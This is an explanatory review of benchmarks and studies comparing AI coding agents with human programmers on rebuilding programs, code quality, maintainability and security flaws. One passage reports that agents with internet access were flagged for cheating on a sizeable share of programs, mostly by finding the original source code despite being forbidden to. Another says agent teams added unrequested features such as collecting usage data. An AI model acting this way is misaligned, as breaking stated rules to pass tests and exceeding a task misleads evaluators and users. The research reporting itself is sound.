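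Each new class is also more likely to have a close match in a larger original. This may be why the likeness score for GPT-5 working alone rises from 0.08 on trivial projects to 0.43 on complex ones, even though its code covers far less of the complex projects. Comparing set-ups within one group avoids this problem, and the team with the loop scored highest in all four groups. The set-ups ranked in the same order on CrystalBLEU, a second measure of similarity.

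Even a perfect likeness score would not mean the code was good. There are many reasonable ways to write the same program, and an agent would lose points for finding a simpler design than the developers did, as well as gain points for reproducing a bug.

### A skeleton for developers

Donato and colleagues call the result a skeleton for developers to expand, which is fair. Most classes did not compile, so no set-up reliably delivered working software, and the larger projects also lacked important connecting parts.

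The study did not have developers finish any of the projects, so it does not show whether the skeleton is useful. A thousand lines with sensible names and layers could save someone a day at the start of a 100,000-line project, or could commit them to a design that they later have to undo. For small programs, the teams sometimes wrote too much, adding unnecessary layers and unrequested features such as the collection of usage data. The sequential team's trivial projects were 2.39 times as long as the originals.

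Donato and colleagues found that much of the code missing from the agent-built versions had accumulated in the originals over time. It included workarounds and half-finished reorganisations, which nobody rebuilding the program would want to copy.

### The original as the standard

A better comparison would run the same tests on both versions. Donato and colleagues could not do this because the original tests call classes and functions by name and the agents chose different names. Other researchers avoid the problem by specifying the names in advance or by testing the program only from the outside, as a user would.

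E2EDev, the benchmark of small web applications described earlier, works this way. Its developers validated the tests on the human-written applications, so the originals meet every requirement and serve as an implicit human standard. The best system met just over half of the requirements. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) makes the standard explicit for Python libraries. Agents rebuild a library from a single written specification, and the benchmark runs the library's own tests on the result. It includes only libraries whose official version passes all those tests.

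The original program cannot fail by this standard, because its own behaviour defines what is correct. If it has a bug, the tests may require the agents to reproduce it. Human programmers rebuilding the same program would probably also fail some of the tests, but these benchmarks do not have people do so under the same conditions. A score of 50% therefore means that the agents matched half of the tested behaviour, not that they are half as good as human programmers.

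### Programs as their own specification

*ProgramBench* (John Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all of the written specification. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. It has to work out the rest by trying inputs and looking at the outputs, then write its own version in any programming language. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

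Another agent wrote the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it did. The median number of tests per program was 770. None of the nine models passed all the tests for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* later reworked the idea into 50 new tasks, partly because of questions of fairness and duplicate tests, which can make one missing feature fail many tests at once. An agent can also fail a test either because it never discovered a feature or because it implemented the feature badly. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), in which agents explore an application through its graphical interface before rebuilding it, measures these causes separately.

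Opus 4.7 did far better in *MirrorCode*, where it had more time and money. This benchmark, which Epoch AI developed with METR, also has agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, though every model failed on the most complex programs. In ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, and nearly all runs ended because the agent chose to submit its work. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. The programs and rules differ too, so the budget is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap, but a ProgramBench score is clearly weak evidence of what a model can do with a larger budget.

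Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At $50 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer's pay would be $4,000 to $34,000, or 16 to 135 times the agent's cost.

This comparison is much better founded than ChatDev's, because the agent's program demonstrably does nearly the same job as a substantial human-written one. But the human time is still an estimate. Rebuilding also avoids most of the costs that dominated the earlier calculation because, unlike a client with a new idea, it starts with a finished program that defines what the new one must do and tests that check the result.

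### Results from autumn 2026

Agents can now do much better than the results with GPT-5. In May, *RepoZero* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reported that the strongest agents passed only 30% to 55% of its rebuilding tasks. By October, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex solved 15 of the 17 projects in *Zero2Repo*.

Besides the requirements document, the agent gets an "interface contract", which fixes the names and arguments the tests will use to call the program. In one task, a library for reading settings files must let users choose how to convert decimal numbers. The contract gives the exact function call, and the hidden test checks that the library reads 0.1 as exactly one tenth, without the small rounding error that computers usually introduce. Pei Yang and colleagues adapted many of the tests from the original projects, and released a task only after a version of the original passed all its tests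 and deliberately faulty versions failed.

The 17 projects took GPT-6 Astra just over four hours in total and cost $80.57, or about 15 minutes and less than $5 each on average. It failed two of them, passing 505 of 507 tests in one and 308 of 320 in the other. Near misses were also common among models lower in the table. Of the 121 failed attempts that reached testing, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests.

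It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over Donato and colleagues' results comes from the model, because the agents in *Zero2Repo* could compile and run their code and had more precise specifications. The same model solved only 12 projects in a different harness, OpenCode. That difference may be due to the harness or to chance, since each combination had one attempt per project.

Real software also has to keep working as users request new features. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build 17 web products, modelled on widely used software, through a total of 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then follows a list of test plans to check each finished product in a browser. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their products passed every plan.

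Those two figures are compatible because each product has about 32 plans. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass in about 52% of products (0.98³²). Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53% on the public part of the benchmark, and the cost per product fell by more than half. The benchmark comes from Replit, which sells this kind of software-building service and uses the results to choose its models.

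These newer results do not settle whether a team is better than a single agent. ProgramBench used one agent because John Yang and colleagues had seen no consistent advantage for teams in earlier benchmarks. They suggest that others use ProgramBench to test teams. Donato and colleagues compared teams with single agents, but used an older model that could not run its own code.

### Rebuilding or remembering

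An agent that rebuilds a well-known program may partly be recalling it. Pei Yang and colleagues deliberately chose their first 11 projects from software that models have very likely seen in training, and they expect lower scores on unfamiliar projects. The newer models in these benchmarks may also have seen the 2025 projects that were too recent to be in GPT-5's training data.

Agents with internet access may look up the answer. The main experiment had no internet access, but John Yang and colleagues also tried allowing it while forbidding the agents to cheat. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating on 36% of programs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% with Opus 4.6, mostly for finding the original source code. The judges often disagreed with one another, so these rates are rough.

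They also had the models write in a different programming language from the original, which should make copying from memory harder. Both Opus models scored lower, as expected if they relied partly on recall, but all three GPT models scored 4.2% higher. Epoch AI found that agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memory probably helps, then, but it doesn't explain most of the results.

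### The same behaviour from different code

ProgramBench tests only behaviour, so it can also show how differently agents write code when it doesn't have to resemble the original. John Yang and colleagues compared the code in the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests with the original programs. The median attempt had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the median original. Only 15% of the attempts were longer than the original, typically for small programs, much as in the Java study.

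The models also wrote fewer functions. In its successful attempts, Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39, compared with 133 in the originals, and GPT-5.4 wrote nine, compared with 88. The average function was between 8% and 62% longer than in the originals, depending on the model.

Some of this difference has little to do with skill. An attempt that fails a quarter of the tests may lack features, which makes it shorter. The models also often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than the languages of the originals, mainly Rust, Go and C or C++. The median original was almost eight years old and had 22 contributors, and people who work on the same program for years have more reason to divide it into many files than an agent that writes it in one session.

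## Defects, design and maintainability in agent and human code

In ProgramBench, agents wrote fewer and longer functions than the original programmers did. That could make the agents' programs harder to maintain, even those that pass every test.

### Measures of code quality

A static analyser reads code without running it and compares it with a list of rules. In a Gomoku game, it can find a variable that the program uses before setting it, but it can't find a win check that ignores diagonals, because it has no information about the rules of Gomoku. Many of its warnings concern code smells, which are features of working code, such as a function hundreds of lines long, that suggest the code will be hard to understand or change.

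Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For code drawn as a graph with *N* steps, *E* arrows between them and *P* separate parts, it is

*G* = *E* − *N* + 2*P*.

Suppose a function places a stone if a cell is empty. It has three steps (checking the cell, placing the stone and ending) and three arrows, which run from the check to the placement, from the check to the end, and from the placement to the end. So *G* = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. For a single function, it is easier to count the decision points, such as "if" and "while", and add one.

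The maintainability index combines complexity with size. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the standard formula as

*MI* = 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *S*,

where *S* is the number of lines of code. *V*, the Halstead volume, is the number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. The line "player = 3 - player" has five symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10.

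A 15-line function with a Halstead volume of 200 and a cyclomatic complexity of 5 scores about 98 on the maintainability index. Ten more decision points would lower the score by only 2.3, but doubling the lines would lower it by 11.2, so the index mostly measures size. Another version adds up to 50 points for comments, and a comment ratio of 0.2 adds about 32 even if the comments are useless.

Duplication is the share of code that repeats other code. A Gomoku program might check rows, columns and the two diagonals with four copies of the same code. If the rule changes from five in a row to six, someone has to edit all four copies and may miss one.

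The most direct measure of maintainability is how much work later changes take. For example, a researcher could ask for a larger board in a game and record how long the change takes, or whether the game still works afterwards. The change is easy if the program defines the board size once and harder if it repeats the number 15 in a dozen places. Such experiments take a lot of work, and *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review, found that most studies infer maintainability from static analysis scores instead.

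### Short programming exercises

Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, compared GPT-4o's solutions to Python problems with human ones. The problems came from websites such as Codeforces and ranged from introductory exercises to competition tasks. GPT-4o worked without tools or other agents. The study tested it in three setups: given only the problem, given the problem with human solutions to it, and after further training on 240 solved problems. The study then analysed the code with SonarQube, a static analyser.

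| | Human | GPT-4o, problem only | GPT-4o, with human solutions | GPT-4o, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged bugs, introductory | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Share of flagged bugs, interview level | 83% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Share of flagged bugs, competition | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Passed tests, 15 solutions each | 100% | 53% | 87% | 47% |

The first three rows show each group's share of all the bugs that SonarQube flagged at a given level, so they depend partly on how many programs the group contained. The further-trained model answered only 480 problems, which may partly explain its small shares.

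SonarQube flagged very few bugs in GPT-4o's code, yet about half of the sampled programs failed when the model was given only the problem. The tool counts patterns that usually indicate an error, and a program can implement the wrong method without containing any of them. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model's code is more reliable.

SonarQube's results for code smells were less favourable to the model. When GPT-4o was given only the problem, the odds of a smell on introductory problems were 3.57 times as high in its code as in human code. On competition problems, its code had fewer smells overall but more that SonarQube rated critical (7.4% of all smells found, against 5.0% for human code). These ratings can be misleading, since SonarQube also rated an unused module import in a short human program as critical.

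Santa Molison and colleagues also report SonarQube's estimates of the time needed to fix an issue, though nobody timed actual repairs. For introductory problems, the estimates were 7.2 minutes for human code and 3.75 for code from GPT-4o given only the problem. For competition problems, they were closer, at 6.95 and 6.14 minutes.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, object that SonarQube's totals mix untidy formatting with serious design problems. They used a tool that detects structural smells to compare code from five models with one human solution for each of 90 competition problems. People stored values in an object that needed them only some of the time more often than the models did. The more capable models tended to write overlong functions.

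The human programs in these studies set a low standard for maintainability, because contestants write quickly and may never open a program again after submitting it. Xu and colleagues compared Codeforces submissions from before 2020 with code from 11 models on 200 problems. The human code had the lowest maintainability index in C and C++ and the second lowest in Python. Yet in Python it also had lower cyclomatic complexity than any model's code, which is possible because complexity has little weight in the index.

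*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found more code smells in Java solutions from all four models it tested (Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon) than in professionally written ones, according to the summary in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality. The gap grew with the difficulty of the task. The comparison assumes that the detection tools work equally well on both kinds of code.

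### The design of a small game

Single-function exercises are a poor test of design, which mainly concerns how a program divides its work among classes. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) used an assignment from a postgraduate course on maintainability. Students had to write a Java program for Kalah, a board game in which each player has six small pits, called houses, and a larger pit, called the store, for captured seeds. The program had to pass 19 tests and be easy to maintain.

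The study included 93 student programs from 2021, before AI coding assistants were widely available, and 57 from 2024. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote the game 90 times. Each model worked alone but received the test results and had up to five attempts to fix its program. The study counted only programs that passed every test. For the main comparison, the prompt specified small classes based on the concepts in the requirements.

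| | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with their own class, out of 6 (median) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Programs with a class for houses | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Programs with a class for stores | 70% | 51% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Share of code in the largest class (median) | 31% | 40% | 41% | 52% | 43% |

The models' programs were generally smaller, with less total complexity, and those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer smells per thousand lines than the students' programs. Zhang and colleagues still consider the models' programs oversimplified. In most of the 2021 programs, a programmer could add a new rule that applied only to stores by changing the store class. In GPT-5.4's versions, the programmer would first have to find every place where the code treats certain pits as stores.

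In a game of about 300 lines, that might take only a few minutes. The study shows that the models left out concepts that students usually included, but not how much work this would cause, because nobody in the study changed the programs. Such omissions could cause more work in a program with hundreds of concepts.

Design advice in the prompt made a large difference to the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the whole game into one class when given no such advice, and used four classes when given detailed advice. Its code smells per thousand lines fell from 425 to 207, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71 to 16. A team like ChatDev could put this advice into its programmer's role prompt, but the experiment shows that a model working alone can use it too.

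The 2024 students' programs were more like the models' in many respects than the 2021 students' programs were, and had more code smells within individual functions. Some of the 2024 students may have used AI, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues chose to represent the models of that period, never produced a passing game in 90 runs each. Differences between the two groups of students could also explain the change.

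### Tidier style, lower maintainability scores

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a team of two agents on 100 tasks. Each task starts from an old version of an open-source Python project, and the agents try to reproduce the behaviour of a later version. The human developers had taken an average of 233 days and 71 commits (recorded sets of changes) to get from one version to the other. An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this cycle up to 20 times.

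Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks that the agents solved. The agents did better with 15 of 20 models on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as names and line lengths, but worse with all 20 on the maintainability index. They also changed fewer lines than the developers, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers used the extra lines to build a better structure.

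A simpler explanation for the shorter changes is that the programmer agent's prompt told it to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of the work. The developers had no such instruction, and they may have reorganised code or added features that the tests do not cover. The lower index is weak evidence of tangled logic because the standard formula depends heavily on code size.

The benchmark also measures whether the agents can keep changing a program without breaking it. Suppose the old version passes 50 tests and the later human version passes 100. If the agents' code passes 75 after the first round, they have closed half the gap and score 0.5. If it then falls to 40, they have lost ten of the original 50 and score −0.2. The overall score is a weighted average,

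*e* = Σ *γ*ⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σ *γ*ⁱ,

where *a*ᵢ is the score after round *i*, and a *γ* above 1 gives later rounds more weight. With *γ* = 1, the two rounds average 0.15. With *γ* = 2, the result is only 0.03, because the later damage counts for more.

Most models broke at least one working test during a task more than three-quarters of the time, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided doing so more than half the time. The agents could not run tests themselves, which makes such damage more likely. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. The study had no single-agent version and no group of people working under the same rules, so it does not show whether the second agent helped or how often human developers would have broken something.

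### Building on agent-written code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, directly compared how well an agent could make later changes to agent-written and human-written code. They took 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems and removed the bodies of the functions that each task involved. An agent then rewrote those functions from a description, and they kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent running on the same model then tried to solve the original task twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human ones. Both the rewriting and the later task were done by a single agent rather than a team.

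The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent-written code instead of human-written code. A negative number means the agent solved more tasks with human code.

| Task collection | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
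| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks, so one or two of them can noticeably change its figures. The results across all models and collections are more informative. Agents solved about 53% of tasks when they started from human code and 48% from agent code. They succeeded only with the human version in 292 cases and only with the agent version in 162. A gap of about five points is modest for one change, but it could grow over many changes.

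Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how a function handles errors or unusual input. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently uses a default. Both pass the existing tests, but a later feature may rely on the error. Cyclomatic complexity and the other static measures of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would succeed.

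This explains only part of the gap. A model that examined 262 of the failures traced 54 to a difference in the first agent's code. The human code also had an advantage because the developers wrote the final tests for a program that contained it, so an agent's function could cause a failure by behaving differently, even if its behavior was reasonable. The models may also have memorized some of the original code.

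The later programmer was always an agent because recruiting enough people would have been too expensive. People might find some agent-written code easier or harder to follow than another agent does.

### Security flaws

A program can also meet its requirements and still have security flaws. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared AI-written and human fixes for the same problems in open-source Python projects, using three static analysers to check for new flaws. If at least two analysers flagged the same file, a researcher inspected the warnings and discarded false alarms.

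Across about 21,000 problems, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed flaws and the developers introduced 12. In one case, the model used a Python command that runs whatever a user types as code, whereas the developers had made the text safe first. In another, it added a password check based on MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easier to guess.

Other systems worked on a smaller set of 2,294 problems:

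| Who wrote the fixes | Confirmed flaws | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

The last four are agent systems, and chance could explain the difference between three of them and the developers. OpenHands was much worse, but 35 of its 44 flaws came from three problems, and its changes for one of these ran to more than 500,000 lines. Two of the four systems ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much older than current models.

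The comparison favours the developers in one respect, because their fixes had been through the projects' normal process before being merged, while Sajadi and colleagues deliberately examined the AI fixes before any person had reviewed them. The results are a good reason to review an agent's code for security, but they don't show how many flaws would remain after a review. The study also did not add a reviewer agent like ChatDev's to any of these systems, so it doesn't show whether one would catch the flaws.

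### Code that projects accept and keep

Studies of whole projects include the effects of human review. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a study that tracked GitHub projects before and after they adopted the code editor Cursor and compared them with other projects. Development sped up greatly at first, but the gain faded. Static warnings and code complexity also rose substantially, and the increase persisted. Another study traced problems in AI-written commits across thousands of projects. Most were code smells, and a substantial share of the problems remained in the latest version.

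GitClear, a company that analyses software development, found that the share of copied and pasted code had risen, while developers were moving less existing code to better places. That suggests more duplication, although other changes in the same years could have contributed. Xu and colleagues found a more favourable trend in over 22,000 repositories linked to scientific papers: after early 2023, maintainability scores rose and estimated bugs fell. But the bug estimates come from a formula based on the symbols in the code, not from a count of faults found.

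None of this shows how often maintainers, the people in charge of a project, accept changes from agents. Sajadi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Patel and colleagues all judged code with tests or tools rather than by asking maintainers. Chen and Stratton offer indirect evidence from 718 firms, where a larger share of changes needed revision after programmers adopted coding agents. Comparing raw acceptance rates could mislead, since people might give agents only the easier tasks. A fair test would give agents and people the same tasks and not tell maintainers who wrote each change.

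In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to study how agent-written fixes affect technical debt over many releases. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in code causes later. They intend to have a single agent, running on three different models in turn, redo fixes that developers made before 2021, and then compare how static measures of debt would have developed in each project. So far they have published the design and hypotheses, but no results.

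### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in whose code they compare as well as in what they measure:

| Study | AI side | Human side | AI code better at | Human code better at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Molison and colleagues | One model | Solutions from programming websites | Avoiding flagged bugs | Passing tests |
| Xu and colleagues | One model | Competition programs | Maintainability index | Simplicity of Python code |
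| Zhang and colleagues | One model with repairs | Postgraduate assignments | Avoiding smells, with two of three models | Giving concepts their own classes |
| Chen and colleagues | Two agents | Open-source projects | Style | Maintainability index |
| Patel and colleagues | One agent | Open-source projects | – | Supporting later changes |

The opposite results for the maintainability index are the easiest to explain. The models did well against competition programmers, who have no reason to prepare their code for others, and badly against the open-source developers in *SWE-CI*, who were working on projects that people had maintained for at least three years.

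Patel and colleagues found that complexity and length do not predict whether the next change succeeds. If that holds, a better static score for either agent or human code does little to predict how well later changes will go. But static measures might matter more over dozens of changes or for human readers.

The studies also disagree partly because models have improved. GPT-4o failed about half of the sampled exercises and did not finish Kalah in any of 90 runs, while GPT-5.4 produced a working Kalah game in all 90. All of these studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, the most successful in *Zero2Repo*, so current agents probably fail less often than the studies report. However, the overlong functions in the study by Zhu and colleagues suggest that better models do not necessarily write better-structured code.

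Recent "human" code may well include code that a model wrote. In the repositories that Xu and colleagues examined, the proportion of Python function names in snake_case, a style that models favour, rose from 40.7% to 49.8% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, although the trend began before AI assistants were common.

### Evidence from a team like ChatDev

The closest evidence for ChatDev comes from the second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which MetaGPT's team of agents wrote complete programs from product requirements. The code often contained duplicated logic and functions with too many branches. The agents also split programs into files that depended heavily on one another, so changing one file might require changing several others.

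The programs that ran were as likely to have structural flaws as those that failed. Program length predicted structural problems almost perfectly, which is less surprising if the measure is a total, because longer programs have more places for a code smell to occur. More detailed requirements did not help, unlike in the Kalah result, perhaps because the Kalah prompts described how to organise the code as well as what it should do.

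The study included human solutions only for the 90 short problems, so MetaGPT's programs have no human versions to compare with, and they have no single-agent versions either. The experiment shows that giving one agent the role of architect does not guarantee good structure, but it does not show that a team writes worse code than a person or a single agent would.

ChatDev's reviewer rarely commented on structure and mostly pointed out unfinished methods and missing imports. A reviewer with different instructions might do better. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* mentions an experimental team in which one agent detects code smells and another tries to remove them. Researchers could test whether the second agent is necessary by giving both jobs to a single agent and asking people to extend the programs from both setups.
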